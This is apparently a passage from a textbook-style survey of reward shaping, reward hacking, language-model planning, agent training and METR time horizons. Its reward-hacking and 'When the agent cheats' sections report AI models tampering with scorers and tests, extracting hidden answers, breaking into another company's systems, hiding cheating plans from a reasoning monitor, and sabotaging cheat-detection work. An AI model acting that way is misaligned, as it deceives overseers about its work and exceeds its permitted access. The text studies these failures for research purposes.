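If cells 1, 2 and 3 have potentials of 0, 1 and 2, moving from cell 1 to cell 2 now earns a bonus of 0.9, and moving back brings a penalty of 1. After discounting the second step, the round trip earns exactly 0. On the direct route, the three bonuses are 0.9, 0.8 and −2, which also add up to 0 after discounting. Going straight to the goal therefore keeps its original return of 0.81, while pacing earns nothing. Abel and Ho give the example of a runner who trains for a marathon by trying to beat the previous day's time. If slower days carry no penalty, the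 runner can collect the reward for improvement repeatedly by slowing down between improvements.

Ng and colleagues also proved that any bonus that isn't a difference of potentials can change the best policy in some environments. A designer who knows more about the environment may still be able to use such a bonus safely. The theorem concerns only which policy is best, so it doesn't guarantee that a safe bonus will help the agent learn.

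### A boat that never finished the race

*Reward hacking* means obtaining high measured reward without doing what the designer intended. The pacing robot is an invented example, but OpenAI reported a real one in 2016. Its researchers trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which players try to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course, not for progress towards the finish, and the researchers used these points as the reward.

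An agent trained to score points in a boat-racing game found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and repeatedly hit three targets as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but its average score was about 20 per cent higher than human players'. The researchers had used the game's points as the reward because they were available and usually go with good racing. A reward for finishing early would have described the race better, so this case does not show that a reward can't express the intended goal.

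### An agent that ran past the coin

*Goal misgeneralisation* can happen even when the reward is correct. Lauro Langosco and colleagues demonstrated it in 2022 with CoinRun, one of the Procgen games. The agent starts at the left of each level, must get past enemies and pits, and earns its only reward by touching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right.

The researchers then moved the coin to random places in new levels. The agent still avoided obstacles skilfully, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level. During training, "get the coin" and "go to the far right" had earned the same reward, as "the last cell" and "the fourth cell" did in the four-cell corridor. When the researchers placed the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of the training levels, the agent missed it much less often.

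In another of their tests, an agent earned reward by opening chests, each of which used up a key. Keys were scarce during training, so collecting every key helped the agent earn more reward. In new levels with more keys than chests, the agent kept collecting keys it could never use.

These two failures need different remedies. In CoastRunners, the designer has to correct the reward. More varied courses might not have helped, because the agent would have been rewarded for circling on any course with a similar lagoon. In CoinRun, the reward was already correct in every situation, but the training levels never separated the coin from the end of the level, so the designer has to add situations in which the intended goal and its substitutes lead to different rewards. That requires noticing which things always occur together in training, which is easy for a coin and a wall but much harder in a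 large environment.

### Do more capable agents exploit flaws more?

In 2022, Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt designed nine flawed rewards for four simulated environments: traffic control, epidemic response, blood-sugar management and an Atari game. They varied the agents' capability by changing network size, training length, the precision of actions or the quality of observations. More capable agents often earned more of the flawed reward but less of the intended one.

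In one traffic task, an agent controlled some of the cars where a side road joined a motorway. Pan and colleagues wanted shorter journeys but rewarded a high average speed. Agents with small networks let the other cars merge, while those with larger networks learned to block the side road. Suppose 25 cars could all travel at 20 miles an hour. If the agent stops five of them so that the other 20 can go at 30, the average speed rises to 24, but the five stopped cars never finish their journeys.

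The intended reward sometimes dropped sharply once an agent passed a certain level of capability. A designer who tests a reward only on weaker agents may therefore miss a flaw that a stronger agent will find.

A mathematical result from the same year suggests that some risk of this kind is almost unavoidable. Joar Skalse and colleagues call a substitute reward *hackable* if a change of policy can raise its return while lowering the return of the intended reward. They proved that, if the agent may choose any policy, including random ones, every substitute is hackable unless it ranks all policies exactly as the intended reward does or one of the two rewards gives every policy the same return. A return is a weighted sum of how often the agent takes each step, so unless the two sets of weights point in the same direction, some change in those frequencies raises one return and lowers the other.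 But the theorem doesn't show that an agent will find such a change, or that the loss will be large.

### Reward hacking in language models

Language models now write and run programs, and their developers often train and test them with automatic checks on the results. In 2025, METR, an organisation that tests AI models, found that OpenAI's model o3 cheated on such checks in 39 of 128 attempts (30 per cent) at one set of research tasks, but in only 8 of 1,087 attempts (0.7 per cent) at a broader set of software tasks. The model could usually see the scoring code in the first set, which probably explains much of the difference. In one attempt, when asked to write a faster program, o3 wrote code that found the correct answer the scorer had already calculated, returned it, and interfered with the timer. Such cheating also distorts estimates of how long a task a model can complete, as a later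 section explains.

Some cheating is hard to distinguish from an honest but unusual solution. Ziqian Zhong, Aditi Raghunathan and Nicholas Carlini avoided this difficulty in *ImpossibleBench* (2025) by changing the tests for programming tasks to contradict the written instructions. A model could then pass only by ignoring the instructions or tampering with the tests, so its pass rate was also its cheating rate. GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of the tasks in one version. Stronger models generally cheated more, as in Pan and colleagues' experiments, but the wording of the prompt also had a large effect.

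In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR concluded in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test's scorer worked.

A correction to the reward can itself be hacked. In 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI used one language model to monitor another's written reasoning during training and flag plans to cheat. This caught many cases that were difficult to spot from the actions alone. But when the researchers also penalised the flagged reasoning, the model eventually learned to cheat without writing down its plans, since this avoided the penalty.

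A model that learns to exploit a flawed reward can also behave badly in other situations. In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave a model documents about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks where those methods worked. After learning to cheat, the model also behaved badly in unrelated tests. When the researchers asked it to help write a program to detect such cheating, it tried to sabotage the work in 12 per cent of attempts. In another version of the training, they kept the reward the same but told the model that cheating was acceptable in these tasks. It still learned to cheat, but most of the bad behaviour elsewhere disappeared.

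## Can language models plan?

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next *token* (a word or part of a word) in a text. If its prompt contains the PDDL files for a task, it can write a plan token by token, without a separate search program. In tests up to 2024, most plans written this way failed. By 2026 the best model in one comparison solved slightly more tasks than a strong planner, but it needed far more computing power and couldn't guarantee a correct plan.

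### PlanBench and disguised names

*PlanBench* (2022), by Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues, is a collection of planning tests for language models. It began with the Blocksworld and Logistics domains. One program generates the questions, and another can check each plan against the rules of the domain, so the scores don't depend on whether a plan looks sensible to a person.

*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) tested several models on 600 Blocksworld tasks and on Mystery Blocksworld, a version with the same rules but misleading names. The two are the same problem to a planner, because it uses only the preconditions, add lists and delete lists. The table shows how many of the 600 tasks each model solved without a worked example.

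| Model | Ordinary names | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 356 | 0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 241 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 213 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | 210 | 1 |
| Llama 3 70B | 205 | 0 |

With one worked example, the best score on the misleading version was 26. Kambhampati and colleagues conclude that the models were probably retrieving plans similar to ones in their training text. A lower score alone wouldn't prove this, since misleading names would confuse people too, but Claude 3 Opus's fall from 356 to 0 means that it relied on the names almost completely.

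### A model that proposes and a verifier that checks

Kambhampati and colleagues also give a general reason to doubt that language models can plan. A model spends a constant amount of computation on each token, while a planner can search for longer when a task is harder. They also distinguish knowing about plans from planning. A model can list the steps of a wedding because many people have written about weddings, but a working plan must also handle steps that interfere with each other, like the subgoals in the Sussman anomaly. When the researchers removed such interactions from their tasks, the models did better.

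Language models also could not reliably catch their own mistakes. In graph colouring, where neighbouring points of a network must have different colours, GPT-4 was no better at checking answers than at finding them. Asking it to criticise its own answers made the results worse, because it sometimes rejected correct ones.

They therefore propose to leave the checking to other programs:

1. The language model proposes a plan.
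2. One or more verifiers check it. For PDDL tasks, a program called VAL checks that the agent can carry out every action and that the plan reaches the goal.
3. If the plan fails, the errors go into the next prompt and the model tries again.

With up to 15 rounds of this feedback, success rose to 82 per cent in Blocksworld and 70 per cent in Logistics, but only to about 10 per cent in Mystery Blocksworld. The verifier guarantees that any plan it accepts is correct under its rules, but the system still fails if the model never proposes a correct plan.

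Kambhampati and colleagues acknowledge that a planner uses far less computation than this loop on tasks it can solve. They recommend the loop for problems that are hard to express in PDDL, such as planning a holiday that includes a variety of sights and stays within a budget. On a travel benchmark, the best prompting methods had succeeded 0.7 per cent of the time with GPT-3.5 Turbo. Ten rounds of feedback raised that rate about sixfold, but most trips remained unsolved.

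### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

*Reasoning models* write out intermediate steps before they answer. They can write more when a problem is harder, which weakens the argument about constant computation. However, *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reported that these models' accuracy collapsed on puzzles above a certain size.

One of the puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for N disks has 2^N − 1 moves. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 solved the 8-disk puzzle, which takes 255 moves, in 18 per cent of attempts and never solved the 9-disk puzzle.

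Some critics blamed the failures on randomness in how models choose tokens. Even if each move had a 99 per cent chance of being right, all 255 moves would be right only 8 per cent of the time. But when the researchers turned the randomness off, R1 failed even sooner, at 8 disks. Randomness was therefore not the main cause, although a model without it can still make occasional errors that ruin a long answer. Such errors are a poor explanation for the failures on River Crossing, a puzzle about ferrying pairs of people under rules about who may be together, because accuracy collapsed at three pairs, which need only 11 moves.

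*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) also objected that the longest Tower of Hanoi solutions exceeded the models' output limits and that some of the larger River Crossing puzzles had no solution. A 15-disk solution has 32,767 moves, and six pairs can't cross in a boat that holds three people. A model that fails such a puzzle hasn't necessarily reasoned badly. But the collapse began at sizes where these objections are much weaker, since three pairs can cross and a 9-disk solution has only 511 moves.

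In tests described in the same reply, several models were asked for a short program that prints the 15-disk solution, and they nearly always wrote a correct one. This shows that they could reproduce the method, but it is weak evidence of planning because the program is a standard textbook exercise. The reply also points out that a long solution need not be hard to find. A simple rule determines every move in the Tower of Hanoi, while a much shorter Blocksworld plan can require many choices.

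### 360 new competition tasks

*The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) compared language models with planners on much larger problems, and a 2026 version added newer models. The researchers generated 360 new tasks in eight domains from the 2023 planning competition, so the models were unlikely to have seen these tasks in training. Some Blocksworld tasks had more than 400 blocks.

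Each model received the PDDL files, a checklist of common mistakes, and solved examples from two other domains. It had one attempt per task and no tools, so it couldn't write and run a search program. VAL checked every plan. The planners had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task, and LAMA stopped at the first plan it found.

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 tasks, more than any other model or planner. Scorpion Maidu, a planner from the 2023 competition, solved 234, GPT-5 solved 205 and LAMA 204. GPT-3.5, the oldest model in the comparison, solved none.

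Some of the models' correct plans had more than 500 steps. A model that got each step right 99 per cent of the time would complete a 500-step plan less than 1 per cent of the time, so these models must make far fewer errors, at least on some tasks. The collapse on puzzles in early 2025 therefore did not reflect a general limit on the length of correct plans models can write.

Corrêa and colleagues then replaced every name in the files with a random string. GPT-5 solved only 152 of these disguised tasks, but Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231. The planner Scorpion Maidu solved slightly more, 234, and its score does not depend on the names. The older Gemini 2.5 Pro dropped only from 155 to 146, but it wrote many more reasoning tokens to solve the disguised tasks.

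The totals hide large differences between domains, each of which had 45 tasks.

| Domain | LAMA | GPT-5 | GPT-5, disguised names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 28 | 21 | 12 |
| Childsnack (making and serving sandwiches) | 18 | 38 | 33 |
| Floortile (robots painting a floor) | 10 | 10 | 3 |
| Miconic (a lift carrying passengers) | 45 | 35 | 28 |
| Rovers | 34 | 14 | 10 |
| Sokoban | 21 | 15 | 7 |
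| Spanner (tightening nuts) | 15 | 45 | 38 |
| Transport (vehicles delivering packages) | 33 | 27 | 21 |

GPT-5's largest lead is in Spanner, where a worker walks towards a gate, can't turn back, and needs a fresh spanner for each nut there. If a planner ignores delete lists, its relaxed plan can tighten every nut with one spanner. The relaxed plan therefore doesn't guide the worker to pick up the others, and the worker can reach the gate with too few. To avoid this, a language model only needs to have the worker collect every spanner on the way. In the 2026 version, planners still did better than the models in Rovers, Miconic and Sokoban.

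### Recall, cost and guarantees

New tasks and random names don't fully separate planning from recall. In some reasoning traces, a model recognised a familiar domain despite the random names, and could then have used a strategy it already knew. The domains are public, and many have a simple strategy that works for tasks of any size. Domains unpublished when the models were trained would be a stricter test.

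The margin between Gemini 3.1 Pro and Scorpion Maidu is also small, at 11 tasks out of 360. With only one attempt per task, another run could change their order.

The models also needed far more computing power. LAMA ran on one processor core with 8 GiB of memory, whereas DeepSeek R1 needs an estimated 1,000 GiB or more of graphics memory. GPT-5's answers cost about $100 in total. A user with thousands of similar tasks would have little reason to pay for a language model in a domain that a planner handles well.

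A planner such as LAMA returns only valid plans, while a language model may return an invalid one. The plan validator VAL can reject it, but the user still has no plan. The comparison accepted valid plans of any length, so it doesn't show whether models can find the shortest ones.

GPT-5.2, a later model, has done much better in some planning domains than in others. In *SafeGen-LLM* (2026), it solved all 96 tasks in Blocksworld and Grippers, while the planners Fast Downward and OPTIC solved 20 and 53. However, the planners had only five minutes per task, and the researchers had deliberately chosen tasks that would strain them. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026) tested direct planning on Logistics, an air travel domain, and Mystery Blocksworld. GPT-5.2's success rates ranged from 6 to 64 per cent across the three, and those of Claude 4.6 from 56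 to 98 per cent.

### Models that write PDDL

Language models can also help a planner instead of replacing it. In a common arrangement, a model turns a request in ordinary language into a PDDL problem file, a planner solves the problem, and the system translates the plan back into ordinary language. *Training the Orchestrator* (2026) traces this arrangement to 2023.

The planner's guarantee covers only the file it receives. If someone asks for the parcel "at the end of the corridor" and the model writes cell 3 instead of cell 4, the planner will return a valid plan for the wrong delivery. According to *TESS* (2026), most methods of this kind also struggle with large numbers of objects and still work only on small classical problems.

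### Models that write heuristics

A safer approach is to have the model write the heuristic. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, asked models for 25 Python functions per domain that estimate the distance to the goal, tried them on training tasks and kept the best. The planner used *greedy best-first search*, which always explores the unexplored state with the lowest estimate. A bad heuristic can waste time, but it can't produce an invalid plan, because the search applies only legal actions.

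The functions that DeepSeek R1 wrote solved 373 of 720 test tasks, compared with 243 for FF's heuristic in the same Python planner. They also solved more than FF's heuristic did in Fast Downward, a planner with much faster code. Generating all the models' functions cost about $7 in total, because the planner can reuse a function for every task in its domain. *Successor-Generator Planning with LLM-generated Heuristics* (2025) applies the idea to tasks that are difficult to write in PDDL. Its method often matches the best numeric planners on standard numeric tasks.

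In *Property-Guided LLM Program Synthesis for Planning*, Pereira, Corrêa and Seipp (2026) tried to get a language model to write heuristics good enough to make search unnecessary. They used *hill climbing*, which moves to a next state with a lower estimate and never goes back. Hill climbing always reaches the goal if the heuristic is *direct*, meaning that every non-goal state it can lead to has a next state with a lower estimate. A program checks this property on training tasks and gives the language model the first state where the property fails.

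One early heuristic failed on a swap in Blocksworld. Block A started on B and C on D, and the goal was to have A on D and C on B. The heuristic counted two actions for each misplaced block, which gave 4. Lifting C reduced the count by 1 but added a penalty of 2, because A was still on top of B, where C had to go. This raised the estimate to 5. Lifting A first had the same effect, so hill climbing stopped before its first move. The final heuristic accounts from the start for the two blocks being in each other's way, so it begins at 6, and lifting either block lowers it to 5.

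Gemini 3.1 Pro needed an average of 3.4 attempts per domain to write a heuristic that passed. With five minutes per task, hill climbing solved an average of 623 of 900 test tasks. Using greedy best-first search, the earlier method of choosing the best of 25 functions solved 573 with the same model, and FF's heuristic solved 298. Only one of 2,700 test runs got stuck, and the other failed runs ran out of time. In Sokoban, the new method solved 30 tasks and FF's heuristic solved 29, so avoiding search gave almost no advantage there.

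### Models that write policies

A language model can also write a program that chooses the actions directly. In *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning*, Chen, Zenn and colleagues (2025) asked models to write a Python policy for each domain. If the policy picks an illegal action, their system substitutes a random legal one. Any plan the system returns is therefore valid, but the policy may run forever without reaching the goal.

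These policies solved 563 of 900 tasks, compared with 557 for LAMA. They solved every task in six domains but none in Floortile or Sokoban. Chen and colleagues then used training tasks to decide, for each domain, whether to run the policy alone or combine it with search, which raised the total to 630. However, some plans in Transport were about 100 times as costly as LAMA's, because the policy sometimes chose random actions that undid earlier ones.

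In *GenePlan*, Murray, Dervovic and colleagues (2026) tried to improve the quality of the plans. Their system keeps a collection of Python planners, repeatedly asks GPT-4o to combine and alter the better ones, and discards those that produce long plans. They scored each plan as the length of the best known plan divided by the length of the plan produced. Across eight domains, the system's planners averaged 0.91, compared with 0.93 for Fast Downward running LAMA's method with a 30-minute limit. Writing a planner cost about $1.82 per domain, and the planner then solved each task in about half a second.

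Two of the eight domains were new, so GPT-4o could not have seen them in training. Its planners solved every test task in both, which is better evidence of generalisation than results in familiar domains. But when Murray and colleagues replaced the meaningful names with generic ones, the method solved no tasks. Some of Chen and colleagues' policies, which came from other models, still solved every task in three domains without meaningful names.

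GenePlan also failed in Sokoban, where no simple strategy works. It wrote its own search algorithm, which solved none of the tasks, while Fast Downward solved most of them. Murray and colleagues suggest that a language model could instead choose between its own programs and an existing planner, depending on the problem.

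## How are language models trained to carry out long tasks?

The language models in the last section mostly wrote a complete plan before anyone carried out the first step. A language-model *agent* takes one step, reads the result and chooses the next, so it can work on tasks where it can't predict what each step will do. Developers build one by connecting a model to a program that carries out the actions it writes. They then train the model by reinforcement learning, often on tasks whose results a computer can check. On the most widely quoted measure, the length of the software tasks that agents complete half the time grew from about four minutes in 2023 to more than ten hours in 2026, although the recent figures are very uncertain.

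### How a text predictor acts

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a program that miscalculates dates in leap years. A surrounding program, called the *harness* or *scaffold*, runs this loop:

1. The harness sends the model the request, a description of the available tools and a record of the steps so far.
2. The model writes some text, which may include a *tool call*, such as a command to open a file or run the tests.
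3. The harness carries out the command and adds its output to the record.
4. The loop repeats until the model writes a final answer or reaches a limit on length.

The loop became popular with ReAct, a method that Shunyu Yao and colleagues published in 2022. Before an action, the model could write a short note about what to do next. The prompt contained one or two worked examples, and the model needed no further training. With the best set of examples, the model succeeded in 71 per cent of games in ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, compared with 37 per cent for an agent trained to imitate experts. METR (2026) still used a ReAct harness to test OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

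*Beyond Pipelines* (Sang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) describes a shift away from early agents, which followed hand-written workflows that fixed when the model should plan, search or summarise. Newer models learn during training when to call a tool, so fewer of these decisions have to be written into the harness.

The loop fits the terms of reinforcement learning quite closely:

| Term | For the agent fixing the program |
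|---|---|
| State | The files, running programs and anything else that affects what happens next |
| Observation | The text that the harness sends to the model |
| Action | A piece of text or a tool call |
| Policy | The model, which gives a probability for every possible next token |
| Goal | The developer's request |
| Reward | In training, for example, 1 if the tests pass at the end and 0 otherwise |

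In *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025) treat a long task as a POMDP because the agent sees only part of the state. They distinguish plain text, which leaves the outside world unchanged, from tool calls, which collect information or change something. Opening a file, like listening in the tiger problem, changes only what the agent knows.

Because the request is part of the input, the model is a goal-conditioned policy whose goals are sentences. A developer can ask for a fix "without touching the other modules", the kind of instruction that a goal state leaves out. But if the reward depends only on whether the tests pass, the model isn't penalized for ignoring that condition.

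### Imitation and human preferences

Training starts with imitation. Developers train a network to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, and then to reproduce good answers to example requests. *Agentic Large Language Models, a Survey* (Plaat, van Duijn and colleagues, 2025) places these stages before reinforcement learning in a typical training process.

Imitation alone works poorly for long tasks because few people record everything they do. A published report leaves out the searches and abandoned ideas behind it, and Sang and colleagues argue that paying people to write complete records would cost far too much. An agent trained only on flawless demonstrations would also learn little about recovering from mistakes, as the OGBench robot with the cube showed.

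The next stage uses a reward learned from human judgements. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues trained a simulated robot to do a backflip, a movement that is hard to define with a formula. A person compared pairs of short clips about 900 times and picked the better one. From these choices a second network, the *reward model*, learned a score r for each clip such that

probability that a person prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

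People should prefer A to B 73 per cent of the time if A scores one point higher, and 88 per cent of the time if it scores two points higher. The robot then trained with these scores as its reward.

OpenAI used the same approach for InstructGPT in 2022. People ranked written answers, and OpenAI used PPO to adjust the language model. People preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. OpenAI also subtracted a penalty from the reward when the model moved too far from the one trained by imitation. Without this penalty, the model could have learned to produce odd text that the reward model happened to score highly.

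As Zhang and colleagues point out, this is a decision problem with only one step. The prompt is the state, the whole answer is the action, and then the episode ends. A model trained this way can learn to write answers that people like, but it gets no practice at responding to a failed command.

### Rewards from automatic checks

In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check an answer, so developers can do without a reward model. The Chinese company DeepSeek made this approach widely known in January 2025 with R1, a reasoning model. DeepSeek trained one version, R1-Zero, without example answers and rewarded it only for correct results and for using the required format. Its success rate on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6 per cent to over 70 per cent during training.

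DeepSeek used *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), which its researchers had introduced in 2024. PPO needs a critic to estimate how well an attempt should go, and for a large language model the critic is usually another large network. With GRPO, the model attempts the same task several times, and the average of the group takes the critic's place. An attempt i with reward rᵢ has the advantage

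Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward in the group) / (standard deviation of the rewards in the group)

Suppose the model makes four attempts at a problem and only the first is correct, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with an average of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. The correct attempt has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, or about 1.73, and each of the others has −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58. The update uses PPO's clipped objective and gives every token in an attempt the same advantage. This makes the tokens of the correct attempt more likely and those of the other three less likely. A penalty again keeps the model close to an earlier version.

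| Correct attempts out of four | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 |
| 3 | 0.58 | −1.73 |
| 4 | 0 | – |

If all four attempts fail, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from them. This is the old problem of sparse reward. If the model solves a task once in 100 attempts, only 4 per cent of groups of four contain a success, compared with 15 per cent of groups of 16. Developers therefore look for tasks that the model sometimes solves. DAPO, a variant that Sang and colleagues recommend for long tasks, discards groups in which every attempt earned the same reward and draws new ones.

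Dividing by the standard deviation is also controversial because it gives extra weight to problems that the model almost always solves or almost always fails. In 2025 Zichen Liu and colleagues proposed removing this division, along with another step that penalized each token less in long wrong answers than in short ones.

### What changes with many steps

An agent that repairs software may make hundreds of tool calls before it earns any reward. GRPO gives all of them the same advantage. If an agent finds the faulty line on its tenth call but fails because it deletes the wrong file on its fiftieth, the update discourages both calls equally. Over many attempts, good calls should turn up more often in successful runs, but the signal is weak. Lang Feng and colleagues (2025) also compared steps taken from the same state in different attempts. This raised the success rate in ALFWorld by more than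 12 percentage points over GRPO.

Another option is to add rewards for progress, such as each additional test that passes. Zhang and colleagues include such rewards in their general description of agent training. However, an agent may collect these smaller rewards without finishing the task, as the racing boat in CoastRunners did.

The agent's observations are also incomplete. It can't know what a file contains until it opens it, and a long run can outgrow the *context window*, the amount of text the model can take in at once. The harness or the model then has to shorten the record. If the summary omits the condition about the other modules, the agent continues without it. Some recent training methods teach the model when to store and retrieve information, just as it learns to use any other tool.

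Practice is also slow and expensive. Suppose each attempt takes half an hour, mostly spent running other programs, and a developer wants 16 attempts at each of 10,000 tasks. Run one at a time, the attempts would take 80,000 hours, or about nine years, so thousands of copies of the environment have to run in parallel. Live websites are even harder to practice on because layouts and pop-ups change between attempts. Sang and colleagues warn that training on open web research can reward a right answer that came from a false source, and that nobody has a reliable automatic check for whether a research report is insightful.

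Sang and colleagues also claim that PPO can't train agents efficiently for long tasks. OpenAI Five learned a long game with PPO, so a task's length alone doesn't rule the method out. But OpenAI Five had frequent smaller rewards and far more simulated play than most language-model environments can provide.

### New abilities, or existing ones made reliable?

Reinforcement learning can reward only what a model has already tried. Researchers disagree about whether this training teaches language models anything new or just makes them produce their best answers more often.

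Yang Yue and colleagues (2025) tested this with *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Suppose a *base* model, before reinforcement learning, has a 5 per cent chance of solving each of ten problems on any attempt. Its pass@1 is 5 per cent and its pass@100 is about 99 per cent. Suppose that after training it solves eight of the problems 90 per cent of the time and never solves the other two. Training has then raised its pass@1 to 72 per cent but lowered its pass@100 to 80 per cent.

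Yue and colleagues found that trained models did better with one attempt at problems in mathematics, programming and questions about images, but the base models caught up and often overtook them when both had dozens or hundreds of attempts. They conclude that current training narrows a model's range to solutions it could already find. Aayush Karan and Yilun Du supported this view in October 2025 with a method that requires no training. They sampled answers from a base model in a way that favours those with a high overall probability, and nearly matched the single-attempt scores of models trained with reinforcement learning on several tests.

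However, a model given 100 attempts can reach a correct number by luck. When Xumeng Wen and colleagues (2025) counted only attempts whose reasoning was also correct, the trained model stayed ahead of its base model on recent AIME problems, even with many attempts. Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a small model for far longer than usual on logic puzzles, mathematics and code. It learned to solve some puzzles that its base model had failed on every attempt.

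Lifan Yuan and colleagues tried to rule out prior knowledge by inventing functions that rearrange strings of letters. They first taught a model each function separately, then used reinforcement learning on combinations of two. The model then solved combinations of more than two, which it had never practised. Training it to imitate correct answers to the same problems did not have this effect.

These results are compatible if the effect of reinforcement learning depends on the tasks. In controlled experiments from December 2025, Charlie Zhang, Graham Neubig and Xiang Yue found that reinforcement learning extended a model's abilities when the tasks were slightly too hard for it, but added much less when earlier training had already covered the tasks.

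For long tasks the distinction matters less than it seems to. If training raises an agent's success rate on each step from 95 to 99.5 per cent, its chance of completing a 100-step task without a mistake rises from 0.6 to 61 per cent. Each step was already within its ability, so pass@k on single steps would show no new skill, yet the agent can now finish tasks that it almost never finished before. (Agents can also correct mistakes, so real success rates fall less steeply.)

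### METR's time horizon

METR measures progress by the length of task that a model can complete. A model's *50 per cent time horizon* is the working time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It runs each model six times per task and fits a curve to the results, which can take the form

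probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a task takes a human, h is the 50 per cent horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon measures difficulty in human time, so a model with a two-hour horizon may need only minutes for a task that takes a person two hours.

METR (2026) published a revised series in January, using 228 tasks. The first five rows of the table come from it.

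| Model | 50 per cent horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 minutes | 32–106 minutes |
| o3 | 121 minutes | 74–201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 214 minutes | 117–480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 minutes | 170–729 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | at least 16 hours | – |

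In March 2026 METR corrected an error in its curve fitting. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes that the figure for Opus 4.6 fell from about 14.5 hours to 12.0, so the January figures for other recent models may be somewhat high too.

METR gives no exact value for Mythos Preview because it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with these tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those, so the times for the rest are estimates. The choice of tasks also affects the measured horizon, and GPT-5's had been 138 minutes on the previous, smaller set.

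The trend is steadier than the individual figures. In the January series, the horizon doubled about every 196 days from 2019, every 131 days from 2023, and every 89 days from 2024. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that in January she predicted a best horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours by early March. She doesn't take that figure literally, but she concluded that her forecast had been much too low.

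In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated the analysis, allowing for errors in the human times, and found that the doubling times changed by less than 10 per cent. But a consistent error in those times as large as the usual difference between two people would multiply or divide every horizon by 2.3. The same proportional increase in the horizon also may not represent the same amount of progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are nearly equally hard for AI models, so going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

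### Half the time is not very reliable

Many users would want an agent to succeed more than half the time. When GPT-5 was released, tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform* that its horizon on METR's earlier set of tasks was 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 per cent success but only 25 minutes at 80 per cent. The previous best at 80 per cent was 20 minutes. Those two GPT-5 points give a b of about 0.8. The fitted curve gives GPT-5 a 26 per cent chance of completing an eight-hour task, and reaches 99 per cent only for tasks of about half a minute. METR doesn't publish 99 per cent horizons because measuring them would take many more very short tasks.

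METR reports that the 50 and 80 per cent horizons have followed very similar trends, but individual models can deviate from them. On the same earlier set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50 per cent horizon of 289 minutes, more than twice GPT-5's, but an 80 per cent horizon of 27 minutes.

A 50 per cent success rate is an average across tasks, and a model's chance of success can differ greatly from one task to the next. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user who knew which tasks fell into the first group could rely on it for those tasks.

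### When the agent cheats

Cheating now affects the estimates more than any choice of curve does. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had run on the same harness. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer, and in another it used trial submissions to learn about hidden tests.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50 per cent horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol | 95 per cent confidence interval |
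|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | – |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Counting attempts that involved cheating as failures may underestimate the model's ability, since it might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Excluding those attempts removes all the data for several of the longest tasks.

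### Newer estimates and real work

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's estimates on 20 November. The new task set includes much longer tasks and some that require judgement. Faisal (2026), citing a report by The Information, writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

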